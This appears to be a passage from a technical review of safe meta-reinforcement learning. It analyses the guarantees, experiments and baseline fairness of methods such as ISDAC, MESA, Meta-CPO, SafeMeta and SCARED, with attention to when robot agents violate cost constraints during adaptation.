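Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the agent knows the test task, but they require a simulator for training. During training, the agent can query the outcome of any action in any state of any training task, and it may violate constraints freely. At test time it can only run episodes, and every policy it runs must keep its expected discounted cost within the limit. A policy's *margin* is the amount by which this cost stays below the limit, so a negative margin means a violation. The constraint signal in their model lies between −1 and 1 per step, so margins lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

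Training produces a library of policies:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and keep a subset in which any two differ by at least ε. The difference between two tasks is the largest gap in any reward, any cost or any transition or starting distribution.
2. Estimate whether nearly every task from the distribution lies within ε of the subset. If not, double the batch and start again.
3. For each task in the subset, learn a near-optimal policy and record its return and margin.
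4. Learn one safe policy π_s that has a margin of at least ξ on all of them.

On the test task, the agent moves from π_s towards a policy from the library:

1. Choose the candidate with the highest recorded return.
2. Before each episode, toss a biased coin. With probability w run the candidate for the whole episode, and otherwise run π_s. At first w = 0.
3. Compare the average return and margin so far with the recorded values. If they differ by more than sampling error and the training error can explain, discard the candidate, choose the next best and set w back to 0.
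4. If the recorded values hold up for long enough, raise w, and continue until it is close to 1.

Let C be the smallest number of tasks such that all but a fraction q of the distribution lies within ε of one of them. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 26q − 9q·ln C, every mixture of candidate and π_s is within budget. The total shortfall in return over K episodes is then at most of order

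√(CK)/((1 − γ)²ξ) + εK/(ξ(1 − γ)³)

up to logarithmic factors. The first term grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per episode falls towards a constant set by ε. With q = 0.001 and C = 1,000, the probability comes to about 0.91.

Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. On the hardest families, no algorithm can find a near-optimal policy that stays within the constraint budget using substantially fewer samples than their algorithm. Both bounds grow at least as fast as 1/ξ², so halving the safe policy's margin ξ at least quadruples the number of samples needed.

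The guarantee that every policy is within budget applies to the expected cost before the coin toss, because the theorem treats the toss as part of the policy. With γ = 0.9, a π_s with a margin of 2, and ε ignored, the first increase sets w to 2/(2 + 20), or about 0.09. From then on, about one episode in eleven runs a candidate that the agent has never tried on this task. That candidate may violate the constraint at every step, so the expected cost of those episodes may be far over budget.

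That changes when we should expect violations. The agent runs only π_s at the start, so the first episodes are the safest of the deployment, and violating episodes can begin only when w rises. Violating episodes should become rarer again as the agent discards bad candidates.

In the initial phase, the algorithm waits for at least 32·ln(4K/q)/((1 − γ)²v²) episodes before it first raises w, where v is the recorded margin of π_s. Since v is at most 1/(1 − γ), the wait is at least 32·ln(4K/q) episodes, or about 317 for K = 50 and q = 0.01. In a 50-episode deployment like those on the in-context grid benchmark, the algorithm would therefore run the safe policy throughout and never adapt.

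C also depends on how the tasks vary. Ni and Kamgarpour have in mind tasks that differ in quantities such as friction or joint damping. If the tasks differ in one such quantity, with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ, then C is roughly proportional to σ/ε, which is manageable. If they differ in d quantities, distributed uniformly, C grows like ε^(−d), and Ni and Kamgarpour concede that training then offers little benefit.

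The bound is much worse for the dark room. Two rooms that disagree about a single hazard differ by 1, the full constraint cost of stepping onto it, so no room is close to any other. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to place 25 hazards on the grid, and although the training distribution favours some of them, no simulator could cover most of that distribution. The best bound that Ni and Kamgarpour cite for safe learning without a training phase replaces C with |S|²|A|, which is about 33,000 for this room. By these bounds, an agent that adapts to hazard maps would do better to learn from scratch than to use its library.

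Their experiment suits the theorem better. It uses a 7 × 7 gridworld with test tasks drawn from a truncated Gaussian distribution. They report that their method kept exploration safe and learned more efficiently than SafeMeta and two safe algorithms that start from scratch.

### Safety at every state

All these results limit an expected cost. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that an agent can stay within such a limit and still enter states it should never enter. They require the agent to be safe at every state it visits, with high probability, which is close to the strictest of the four requirements in the previous section.

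The agent plans over the information state s = (x, b), where x is the physical state and b is the agent's belief, a probability for each task it might be in. After each step, the agent updates b by Bayes' rule. Planning over x alone isn't enough because the same cell can be safe to enter under one belief and dangerous under another.

The central quantity is the safety value Q(s, a), the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. For the safest possible policy, Li and colleagues prove that

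Q(s, a) = g(s) · Σ_o P(o | s, a) · V(s′), with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

Here g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if not, o is a possible next observation, and s′ is the resulting information state, including the updated belief.

A small example shows why the equation needs to include the belief. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in either of two rooms. The left door hides a hazard in the first room, and the right door hides one in the second. If the robot walks through a door immediately, it stays safe with probability 0.5. Suppose each room also has a harmless cell that gives a small reward in the first room and none in the second. If the robot visits that cell first, it learns which room it is in and can pick the safe door, so the plan has a safety value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

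This equation can have more than one solution, which makes it awkward to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ_h:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ_h)·g(s) + γ_h·g(s) · Σ_o P(o | s, a) · V(s′)

The discounted equation provably has exactly one solution, and for any fixed policy the discounted value provably approaches the original as γ_h approaches 1. The discounted value is the probability that the episode ends before any violation, if it ends after each step with probability 1 − γ_h, so later violations reduce the value less. With γ_h = 0.99, the value is about 0.95 even when a violation is certain to happen 300 steps from now.

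These theorems describe the best achievable probability of staying safe, but they don't guarantee that it is high. In a dark room with evenly scattered hazards, a route across four untried cells is safe with probability of about 0.22, while standing still is safe with probability 1. An agent that must keep this probability near 1 therefore avoids early violations by not moving at all.

The practical algorithm, ISDAC, replaces the exact belief with a neural encoder, which turns the history into a distribution over a short vector describing the task. One pair of networks learns the safety value and the safest action, and another pair learns to maximise reward. At each step the agent samples one task vector and proposes an action to maximise reward. If the learned safety value falls more than a small tolerance below 1, the agent takes the safest action instead. In this report's terms, this is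 a hard shield over an agent with fixed weights, and it also operates during training.

ISDAC omits part of this theory. In the exact equation, V(s′) includes the belief after the next observation, which gives the harmless cell its value. ISDAC's training target for the safety value uses the same task vector before and after the step, so it doesn't account for what the agent might learn in between. ISDAC also samples a single vector, so the agent acts on one guess about the task for that step. If the guess is wrong, the shield may approve a door that the exact calculation would rate at 0.5.

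Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on two versions of HalfCheetah, with three random seeds each. In one, the robot earns reward for running forwards or backwards and must keep its speed below 6.0. In the other, it must match a target speed between 0 and 3 while staying below 1.5, so about half the targets conflict with the limit. There were 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks. PEARL, a standard method that infers the task from experience but has no safety mechanism, earned high returns with severe violations. Adding a penalty on expected cost reduced the violations, but not to near zero. ISDAC kept them near zero with competitive returns.

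This is good evidence that the shield works, but it hardly tests safety under uncertainty. The speed limit is the same in every task of each experiment, so the agent can learn it during training. At test time only the direction or the target speed is unknown, whereas in SafeVelocity the limit itself is hidden. The plots show violations against training progress, so they can't show whether the few remaining violations occur early in adaptation. Li and colleagues left out SafeMeta, Meta-CPO and the method of Khattar and colleagues because they couldn't get satisfactory performance from them within the study's interaction budget.

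### Test tasks outside the training family

The guarantee of Khattar and colleagues is the least affected by an unfamiliar task, mainly because it is the weakest. Their single-task bound holds for any task. If the starting policy gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, D_t is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. That maximum is 460 times the 0.01 used above for a well-matched start, and CRPO would then need about 460 times as many iterations for the same bound, even with a learning rate that suited the new task. One bad task barely changes the average over tasks. For example, after 99 tasks exactly at budget, an overrun of 5 on the hundredth raises the mean violation by 0.05.

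SafeMeta's induction can fail at its first step on a task outside the family. The starting policy is within budget on tasks in the family, but it may already exceed the budget on other tasks. The condition for the update then fails, and a safe update may not exist. The designer can widen the family to include more unusual tasks, but that increases R and therefore B, so the strict version loses more return.

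Ni and Kamgarpour's method tolerates some distance between the new task and the subset. Their analysis implies that the margin of π_s shrinks by at most L times the distance to the nearest task in the subset, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, L is 190, so a safe policy with a margin of 2 is guaranteed to stay within budget only on tasks within about 0.01 of one in the subset. This bound is a worst case, and some policies are safe for reasons the analysis doesn't use. For example, standing still is safe in any dark room. The test in step 3 also gives some protection, since the agent compares the observed cost of π_s with the recorded value before it raises w. However, the agent has to run π_s to observe its cost, even if π_s is unsafe on the new task.

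Li and colleagues' result depends entirely on the prior. Bayes' rule cannot give weight to a task with zero prior probability, and if an observation is impossible under every task in the prior, the update is undefined. Even a prior that includes the true task can cause collisions if it is inaccurate. In SafeDarkRoom, the training hazards cluster around the centre and the test hazards lie mostly near the edge. A robot with a correct belief about the training rooms would be most cautious near the centre, where it starts and where the test room has few hazards, and least cautious at the edge. It would correct this belief by hitting hazards at the edge, in whichever episode it first went that far.

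## Agents that adapt by updating weights

The experiments on agents that adapt by gradient steps differ in who collects data from the new task, what the agent updates, and whether accidents during data collection count as violations.

### Adapting the critic before the policy

A robot learns to be safe from examples of unsafe behaviour, but every example it generates itself is another violation. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses past violations from other environments. It meta-trains a cost critic on stored data and adapts it to the new environment before the agent begins to learn its task there.

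In their set-up the first violation ends the episode, and the critic's output Q(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of a violation. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

c + γ(1 − c) · Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The method has three phases:

1. Train the critic on data from several environments with the MAML objective, so that it predicts violations well after one gradient step on a given environment's data.
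2. Take a few hundred gradient steps on a small dataset from the test environment. On the same data, train a *recovery policy* that chooses the actions with the lowest predicted risk.
3. Let the agent learn its task in the test environment. If Q is at or below a threshold for the action it proposes, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and both policies keep learning.

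Phase 3 amounts to a hard shield that replaces unsafe actions, but its horizon is short. With the default γ of 0.8 and threshold of 0.1, a violation that is certain to happen in 11 steps scores 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09, so the shield allows the action.

Luo and colleagues expect the critic to be too pessimistic at first and to relax as it learns from the agent's own behaviour. If so, the shield is least permissive at the start, which protects the early episodes but also restricts exploration. They attribute the pessimism to training data that consist largely of violations, but by their own counts violations make up only 3.5% to 28% of the training transitions. A more likely reason is that the critic predicts what would happen if the policies that collected the data stayed in control, and those policies were random or only partly trained.

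The experiments covered five simulated tasks. In two navigation tasks, the same action could move the agent differently in different environments. In Cartpole-Length, the agent balanced a pole that was longer at test time than any in training. In HalfCheetah-Disabled and Ant-Disabled, a running robot lost power in one joint and violated the constraint if its head or torso hit the ground. The unsafe states were therefore the same in every environment and only the behaviour that led to them changed, whereas in the dark room the hazards themselves move.

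Luo and colleagues compared MESA with five alternatives:

- an agent with no safety mechanism;
- Recovery RL, which trains the same kind of shield using only data from the test environment;
- a multi-task version, which pools all the training data without optimising for fast adaptation;
- CARL, an earlier safe meta-learning method that plans cautiously with a learned model of the dynamics;
- CARL restricted to stored data.

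In the reported experiments, MESA reduced violations by up to half over five random seeds, at similar task performance. The advantage was clearest on the two disabled robots. On Cartpole-Length the methods performed about equally, and in the navigation tasks the multi-task version came close to MESA, perhaps because safe behaviour there hardly depends on the dynamics. CARL did best on one navigation task but made little progress on the other. On the disabled robots it generally satisfied the constraints because it made little progress on the task.

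The agent with no safety mechanism collided so often in the navigation tasks that it never learned to reach the goal. Each collision ended the episode before the agent could explore further, so a shield can speed up learning in this setting. It may not do so in SafeDarkRoom, where the robot can keep walking after it steps on a hazard.

Luo and colleagues plot the cumulative number of violations during phase 3. An episode can contain at most one violation, so if the curve is drawn against episodes, its slope is the violation rate. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens would mean that violations come early. These plots give evidence about early violations, but they start only after the critic has adapted.

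### Violations in the adaptation data

The data for phase 2 must come from the test environment. Luo and colleagues collected them with a random policy and let each episode continue after a violation. The table shows how many violations the datasets contain.

| Task | Transitions per training dataset | Violations in it | Transitions in test dataset | Violations in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 10,000 | 680 | about 100 | 15 |
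| Navigation 2 | 10,000 | 1,200 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cartpole-Length | 20,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah-Disabled | 400,000 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant-Disabled | 400,000 | 113,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The cumulative curves leave all of these out. (The two kinds of count are not directly comparable, because a robot lying on its head adds a violation at every step of the stored data but only one in phase 3.)

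Whether the violations in the test dataset should count depends on where the data come from. If the operator already has a log of this robot with this joint disabled, using it causes no new violations. If the joint has just failed, no such log exists, and someone has to let the robot fall over to produce one. The most exploratory part of the adaptation then happens before violations are measured.

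On HalfCheetah-Disabled, the method worked almost as well with a quarter of the original test dataset, but performance dropped more clearly with an eighth or a sixteenth. A quarter is 10,000 transitions, or ten episodes, and at the same rate it would contain about 600 violations. By comparison, an in-context agent's entire deployment in SafeDarkMujoco lasts at most 1,500 steps.

The comparison with Recovery RL and the multi-task version is still fair, since both used the same test data as MESA. Recovery RL also took 10,000 gradient steps on those data by default, while MESA took 500. So meta-training seems to reduce violations once the test data exist, at least on the disabled robots.

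Luo and colleagues also trained on HalfCheetah with joints that had failed completely, then tested with joints that had lost only part of their power. MESA again had fewer violations than the multi-task version and did better on the task. But a weak joint lies between a failed one and a healthy one, and the training data contain examples of both, so the critic may have been interpolating.

Kwon and colleagues later based their 2026 shield for in-context agents on a learned critic. Their critic conditions on the history instead of taking gradient steps. Most work on weight-updating agents instead put the constraint into the policy update.

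### Constraining each update

Cho and Sun built Meta-CPO on an existing algorithm called constrained policy optimisation, or CPO. Starting from weights φ, CPO looks for new weights φ′ that maximise the estimated gain in reward,

g · (φ′ − φ), subject to b + a · (φ′ − φ) ≤ 0 and ½‖φ′ − φ‖² ≤ r

where g and a are the gradients of reward and cost, b is the current expected cost minus the limit, and r restricts the size of the step. If no step of the permitted size satisfies the cost constraint, CPO ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as it can.

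Meta-CPO uses CPO as the inner update of a MAML-style loop. In each round of meta-training, it samples five tasks and takes five CPO updates on each. To improve the shared starting weights θ, it must calculate how changing θ would change the adapted weights. Ordinary MAML does this by differentiating the simple formula that produces the adapted weights, but in Meta-CPO they are the solution of an optimisation problem. Because the problem is convex, its solution satisfies a known set of equations, which Meta-CPO differentiates instead. Cho and Sun call this differentiable convex programming.

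The step that updates θ also has a cost constraint, but it limits the cost of the adapted policies, averaged over the sampled tasks. It does not directly limit the cost of the starting policy, which collects the first batch of data on a new task, so one would expect early violations. Suppose the starting policy has an expected cost of 20 on the new task, the limit is 5, and one update can lower the cost by at most 4. Even if every update achieves the full reduction, the agent collects successive batches at expected costs of 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, and the first four exceed the limit.

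Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds. In Point-Circle, the robot earns reward for circling inside a safe region. Car-Circle-Hazard adds hazards to avoid, and in Point-Button the robot must touch one button while avoiding others. The test tasks were harder than the training tasks and mostly outside the training range. For example, Car-Circle-Hazard had 3 to 7 hazards in training and 7 to 12 at test.

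Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with CPO without meta-learning, and with TRPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, both with and without meta-learning. Meta-CPO learned the new tasks quickly and satisfied the constraints. TRPO reached high returns but with large constraint violations, and CPO was unstable at test time. In Car-Circle-Hazard, Cho and Sun also lowered the cost limit from 10 in training to 5 at test time. Meta-CPO adapted to the lower limit, while the other methods were unstable or failed.

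They plot test return and cost by iteration, with the limit as a dashed line. Such curves are relevant to early violation because they can show how long the cost stays above the limit. But, as in Xu and Zhu's plots, each point covers a whole batch of episodes.

The implementation also departs from the theory. The software for differentiating through the optimisation problem could handle only small networks, so the policy had two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Cho and Sun had to replace CPO's usual measure of step size, which compares the policies' action probabilities, with the plain distance between their weights. They acknowledge that this change can compromise the guarantee that each update improves the policy, and use several inner updates to reduce the problem.

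In 2024, Guan and co-authors proposed a different way to use task data. According to Moeini and colleagues, the method learns a cost-aware context encoder, a network that turns recorded experience into a description of the task. Its training uses supervised relabelling of costs and contrastive learning, which usually means making descriptions similar for data from the same task and different for data from different tasks. Two rooms with the same goal but different hazards should then get different descriptions, which an encoder trained only on rewards might not provide. Such an encoder can in principle update its description without changing any weights, so the method is closer to in-context learning than MESA or Meta-CPO is.

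### Flat cost curves on the in-context benchmarks

Xu and Zhu's 2025 method, SafeMeta, was designed to prevent an unsafe first batch by also constraining the starting policy. Moeini and colleagues tested it on their in-context benchmarks, together with MAML trained with a cost penalty. Two later studies by Kwon and colleagues also include both methods. All three papers plot cost by episode, so their curves give evidence about early violations.

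In Moeini and colleagues' experiments, MAML with a penalty did not achieve both safety and good returns in any environment. SafeMeta earned higher returns in the velocity tasks but did not reduce its violations, although it kept updating its weights during the test. Both methods' returns and costs stayed much the same whether the user set a low or a high cost budget.

In the shielding study, Kwon and colleagues report that these baselines either failed to reduce cost consistently or became so cautious that they lost return. On HalfCheetah, SafeMeta earned a higher total return than their shielded agent, but with a budget of 1, SafeMeta's average cost was around 6. That would exceed even the largest budget in the test range, 5.

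The distillation study shows the curves most clearly. Kwon and colleagues report that in the velocity tasks, SafeMeta's return stays near 210 and its mean cost near 2.5 from the first episode to the last. MAML with a penalty has a cost below 1 but a negative return, so it stays fairly safe by not accomplishing the task. In the grid and navigation tasks, neither method's return rises steadily either.

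If an agent's costs are similar in every episode, its violations are spread roughly evenly across the deployment. In a deployment of 20 episodes with a fixed budget, the first episode would contain about 5% of the excess cost. Such an agent exceeds its budget because it has not adapted, and running more episodes does not lower its costs.

A flat cost curve is not a failure in itself, though, because SafeMeta is supposed to stay within budget from the start. The level of the curve matters more than its slope. Suppose that SafeMeta's cost in the velocity tasks was 2.5 in every episode, whatever the budget. It would exceed the budget in half of the deployments if budgets were drawn uniformly from 0 to 5, but in only a sixth if they were drawn uniformly from 0 to 15. The studies use both ranges, and the mean cost alone doesn't show which violation rate is closer to the truth.

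### Were the baselines given a fair test?

The people who ran SafeMeta in these three papers all had competing methods of their own. Moeini and colleagues took some care, using Xu and Zhu's original code, training for 15,000 meta-iterations with 20 tasks in each, and searching for good hyperparameters. Li and colleagues also had trouble getting SafeMeta to work, and Ni and Kamgarpour's method beat it. Meta-CPO did well in Cho and Sun's experiments but lost to SafeMeta in Xu and Zhu's, and SafeMeta then lost to SCARED in Moeini and colleagues'. I would expect some of this pattern even if the methods were equally good, because authors know best how to tune their own methods.

 

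Some of the settings may have kept the curves flat. Moeini and colleagues list a maximum KL divergence of 0.001, which limits how far each update can move the policy. If that limit applied at test time, one update could change the probability of an action by at most about 2 percentage points, averaged over states, and 20 updates by at most about 45. A robot that walked onto a hazard 90% of the time would typically still do so at least 45% of the time at the end of a 20-episode deployment.

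The penalty weight may also explain why MAML's behavior does not change with the budget. It was fixed at 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal in SafeDarkRoom. If the penalty applies to all cost, and not just to cost above the budget, a route to the goal across two hazards scores −1, while standing still scores 0. MAML with this penalty should then avoid such a route even with a budget of 10.

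The networks may also have differed in size. Moeini and colleagues describe the baselines' 205,510 parameters as comparable to SCARED's, but elsewhere they report about 6 million for SCARED on the grid.

The amount of experience used in each update is also unclear. If each update used 1,500 steps, the listed batch size, 20 updates would give the baselines 20 times as much experience as an in-context agent gets in the continuous tasks, making their failure more striking. Poor adaptation would be expected if each update used only the latest episode, because the agent would have estimated its gradients from at most 75 steps.

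SafeMeta and MAML choose actions without looking at earlier episodes, and Moeini and colleagues attribute the poor results to this. Lacking memory does handicap a policy. It can store the positions of hazards in its weights, because it observes its own position, but it can't keep track of which cells it has already searched. However, the methods also differ in their training algorithm, objective and step size, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of memory. A better test would give SafeMeta a memory that persists across episodes and leave the rest unchanged. Kwon and colleagues describe the baselines in the shielding study as having an added context encoder, but also write that these baselines do not condition on histories from earlier episodes.

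The figures of 210 and 2.5 need the most caution because Kwon and colleagues took them from a preliminary study with a different protocol and show them only for context. They cannot be used to rank SafeMeta against the distilled agents.

SafeMeta's average cost of around 6, with a budget of 1, is harder to explain away. Its assumptions fit the velocity tasks best, because the test limits come from the same range as the training limits. To be safe throughout that range, a starting policy would have to run slowly enough for the lowest limit, which requires no memory. The high cost suggests that meta-training never produced the safe starting policy that Xu and Zhu's proof requires, or that the updates did not keep it safe.

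## Transformers trained by reinforcement learning under a budget

SCARED, the in-context method that outperformed SafeMeta and MAML, uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer to adapt within a budget. Moeini and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as the first method for safe adaptation in in-context reinforcement learning. (The name stands for Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual.)

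They wanted the agent to respond to the budget as well as keep to it, acting more boldly when the budget is large and more cautiously when it is small. For K test episodes τ_1, …, τ_K, the problem is to

maximise E[G(τ_1) + … + G(τ_K)] subject to E[G_c(τ_k)] ≤ δ for every k

The constraint applies to each episode separately, but the objective counts the return from all K episodes, so an agent benefits later from using its early budgets to find the goal.

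### One multiplier for all episodes

The usual way to train under a constraint is to put a price on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. With one multiplier λ_k per episode, training would maximise

E[Σ_k G(τ_k)] − Σ_k λ_k (E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ)

while raising λ_k when episode k is over budget and lowering it when the episode is under budget. A deployment of 50 episodes needs 50 multipliers.

Moeini and colleagues give two reasons against using a separate multiplier for each episode. First, the designer would have to fix the number of episodes before training. In shorter runs, the later multipliers would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable, and in longer runs, the extra episodes would have no multiplier. Second, the constraints all come from the same cost function and differ only in the episode number, so one multiplier should be enough.

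The first reason mattered little in their experiments, because they fixed the number of episodes at 50 on the grid and 20 elsewhere. They report that SCARED was easier to tune and more stable than the naive method on SafeDarkRoom, but that comparison plots return and the critic's value estimates during training, so it isn't evidence about cost.

A single ordinary multiplier has a different problem because it penalizes even cost that the budget allows. Suppose the budget δ is 5, the multiplier λ is 0.5, and the robot can reach the goal by a route with a cost of 4. The route scores 1 − 0.5 × (4 − 5) = 1.5, while standing still scores 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 5) = 2.5, so the robot stands still even though the route is within budget.

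SCARED therefore charges only for overspending. Write g_k(π) = E[G_c(τ_k)] − δ for the expected overspend in episode k under policy π, and [x]₊ for the larger of x and 0. Training alternates between two updates:

π ← the policy that maximises E[Σ_k G(τ_k)] − λ Σ_k [g_k(π)]₊

λ ← [λ + η · max_k g_k(π)]₊

where η is a step size. In the example, the route now scores 1 and standing still scores 0, so the robot goes. A route with a cost of 8 would score 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and the robot would stay where it is.

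The change in λ depends only on the worst episode. If the budget is 5 and four episodes have expected costs of 9, 6, 4 and 3, the overspends are 4, 1, −1 and −2. The penalty is 5λ, and λ rises by 4η. An ordinary single multiplier would give a penalty of only 2λ, because the two episodes under budget would offset part of the overspend. So if an agent overspends only in its first, exploratory episode, that episode alone keeps raising λ.

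### The actor, the critics and the remaining budget

No one can compute the best policy exactly, so SCARED approximates the first update with an actor-critic algorithm. The *actor* is the policy network. The two *critics* predict future reward and future cost. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a training task and a budget, and run K episodes with the current policy. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, along with the state and the history.
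2. Store the run, and draw a batch of stored runs.
3. Move the reward critic Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), and the cost critic Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy would take next.
4. For an action â sampled from the policy, change the actor to reduce −Q(s, â) + λ · v · Q_c(s, â). The switch v is 1 if the recorded episode went over budget and 0 if it didn't.
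5. Change λ in proportion to the cost of the worst episode minus δ.

The switch serves the same purpose as the [·]₊ in the objective. The actor learns only from reward when an episode stays within budget, and learns to avoid cost at every step of any episode that exceeds it.

However, the theory compares *expected* cost with the budget, while the algorithm uses the *recorded* cost of each episode. With a budget of 5, the earlier policy that incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal frequency receives no penalty in the theory, but the switch turns on in half of its episodes. λ can also rise when an agent satisfies every constraint in the objective. For example, an agent whose expected cost is 3 in every episode may still incur a cost of 8 in one episode out of 50, which raises λ. The algorithm therefore seems to push towards keeping every episode within budget, which is stricter than the stated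 requirement.

(The printed pseudocode has two apparent slips. It resets the running maximum at every episode, which would leave only the last episode's cost to drive λ. It also lists δ as a fixed input, although the policy would have no reason to respond to the budget unless the switch used the sampled one.)

The network turns each step's state, action, reward and cost into a vector and feeds the sequence to a four-layer transformer. Its context holds 1,500 steps, enough for 50 episodes of 30 steps or 20 of 75, so a deployment of either length fits entirely in context. Training budgets ranged from 1 to 15 on the grid and from 10 to 50 in the navigation tasks. The test budgets in these tasks fell within those ranges, although the layouts were unusual.

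### What the fixed-point theorem covers

A fixed point is a policy and a multiplier that the two updates leave unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at any fixed point satisfies all K constraints and has the highest return of any policy that does. Conversely, every such optimal policy belongs to some fixed point.

The theorem assumes that expected return and cost are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that an optimal policy within budget exists. It also assumes a *zero duality gap*, meaning that the best return under the constraints equals the value of the Lagrangian problem for some set of optimal multipliers λ*_1, …, λ*_K, one per episode.

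A fixed point is safe and optimal. If the worst episode were over budget, λ would rise, so at a fixed point every episode must be within budget and the penalty must be zero. Any other policy within budget also has zero penalty, so it can't have a higher return than the fixed-point policy, which maximises return minus penalty.

The converse depends on the second assumption. Once λ is at least as large as the largest λ*_k, overspending costs the agent at least as much as it could gain in return. This is the "exact penalty" in the name: a finite multiplier is enough to enforce the budget, and a multiplier above that level doesn't make the ideal policy more timid, because a policy within budget pays nothing. (The theorem claims a fixed point for every λ at or above the largest λ*_k, but the proof covers only that value itself. If the best policy is strictly under budget in every episode, a larger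 λ would shrink at the next update, so it can't be part of a fixed point.)

The second assumption is doubtful at a budget of zero, the lowest value in the SafeVelocity test range. The usual condition for a zero duality gap is that some policy has a total cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible at zero because costs can't be negative.

Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a trained network. The theorem describes where the updates would stop, but Moeini and colleagues leave proving that the updates get there outside the scope of their work. In the theorem, the first update finds the best possible policy, whereas the network takes small gradient steps based on critics that can be wrong. The derivation also covers only a single training task, while the actual algorithm uses one λ for many tasks and budgets.

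The larger gap is between training and test, because the constraints apply to the test task, which the algorithm can't access during training. Even if the robot's expected cost is within 5 in every episode of every room with hazards near the centre, the theorem for SCARED puts no limit on the robot's cost in a room with hazards near the edge. The theorem doesn't cover any task outside training, however similar, whereas SafeMeta's guarantee at least covers a known family of tasks.

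### Results by episode and by budget

The evidence that SCARED adapts safely is therefore experimental. Moeini and colleagues averaged its performance over 100 budgets in each of their five environments. In all five, return rose and cost fell as the history grew.

Raising the budget input, without changing anything else about the network, increased the total return in every environment. Moeini and colleagues report that the highest episode cost in a deployment closely followed the budget and that nearly all episodes stayed within it. This is consistent with an algorithm that reacts to the worst recorded episode.

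Many deployments could still be unsafe even if nearly all episodes stay within budget. If half of the 50-episode deployments had one episode over budget, 99% of episodes would still comply. The plotted maximum is also an average over test tasks, so if it equals the budget, some deployments must exceed the budget unless the worst episode in every deployment has a cost of exactly δ.

Kwon and colleagues report figures for SCARED without a shield in their shielding study, which uses its own version of the benchmarks. The last column is the mean cost divided by the midpoint of the budget range.

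| Environment | Test budgets | Mean episode cost | Mean cost ÷ mean budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1–15 | 1.66 | 21% |
| Point | 10–50 | 4.0, from episode 3 | 13% |
| Car | 10–50 | 2.95, from episode 2 | 10% |
| HalfCheetah | 0–5 | 1.84 | 74% |
| Ant | 0–5 | 1.34 | 54% |

On the grid and in navigation, SCARED left most of its budget unused, partly because a robot that knows the way has no reason to hit anything. But Kwon and colleagues also found that with a budget near 1 on the grid, SCARED's total return stayed below 10. If those deployments had the usual 50 episodes with a reward of at most 1 each, the robot reached the goal in fewer than one episode in five. With a shield, the same agent exceeded 40 and met the budget on average, so the task allowed a higher return. Training against the worst recorded episode could well produce such caution.

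### What a falling cost curve shows

In the navigation tasks, cost can fall a long way without any violation, so a falling cost curve is not evidence that violations come early and then stop. The SCARED study's plots of mean cost by episode cover all four methods and all episodes, and their axes end at roughly 12 for Point and 15 for Car, while the average budget was 30. A robot that incurred a cost of 9 in its first episode and 3 in its last would have a steeply falling curve but would never exceed even the smallest budget of 10.

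The mean costs in the table give an upper bound on the rate of later violations. Because costs are never negative, an agent with a mean cost of m can exceed a budget of b in at most a fraction m/b of its episodes. Averaged over budgets from 10 to 50, this gives a violation rate of at most about 16% in Point from the third episode on, and 12% in Car from the second, as long as the agent's mean cost doesn't fall when its budget rises. On the grid the bound is 32%. The true rates may be far lower. The Point and Car bounds also leave out the first episodes, which matter most for judging early violations.

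In the velocity tasks, by contrast, the pooled mean can hide frequent budget violations. If SCARED's cost in HalfCheetah were 1.84 at every budget, it would exceed the budget in 37% of deployments. Its cost actually responds to the budget, so the real figure is probably lower.

In the grid and navigation tasks, episodes end at the goal, so cost may also fall simply because episodes get shorter. HalfCheetah and Ant have no goal, so a fall in cost there is better evidence that the agent has learned about the hidden speed limit, particularly since its return also rises.

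Comparing two plots suggests that in Car, the worst episode comes after the first in a good share of deployments, when the agent has already gathered some experience. If the highest episode cost follows the budget closely, it should average about 30 over the range of budgets, but the mean cost of the first episode can't be much above 15, roughly where the axis ends. The same comparison is inconclusive on the grid, where the average budget is 5.5 and the cost axis extends to about 6.

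This inference is rough because it relies on axis ranges and the word "closely". Still, it gives reason to doubt that the first episode accounts for nearly all of the danger, even for an agent whose average cost falls. Costs in single episodes vary a lot around the average, and the 19 later episodes provide many chances for a high-cost one.

### Distilling a safe learner

Moeini and colleagues also built an imitation baseline called safe algorithm distillation, or Safe AD. They ran PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe algorithm that puts a multiplier on cost, and distilled its learning histories into a transformer. Besides the history, the transformer receives the return and the cost still to come in the episode. During training, these two numbers are computed from the recorded episode. At test time they aren't yet known, so the user supplies targets instead.

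On the grid, Safe AD behaved like SCARED but was slower and weaker. It failed in the navigation tasks, where its return improved over the deployment but its cost did not fall, and in Ant, where its cost rose from episode to episode while its return declined.

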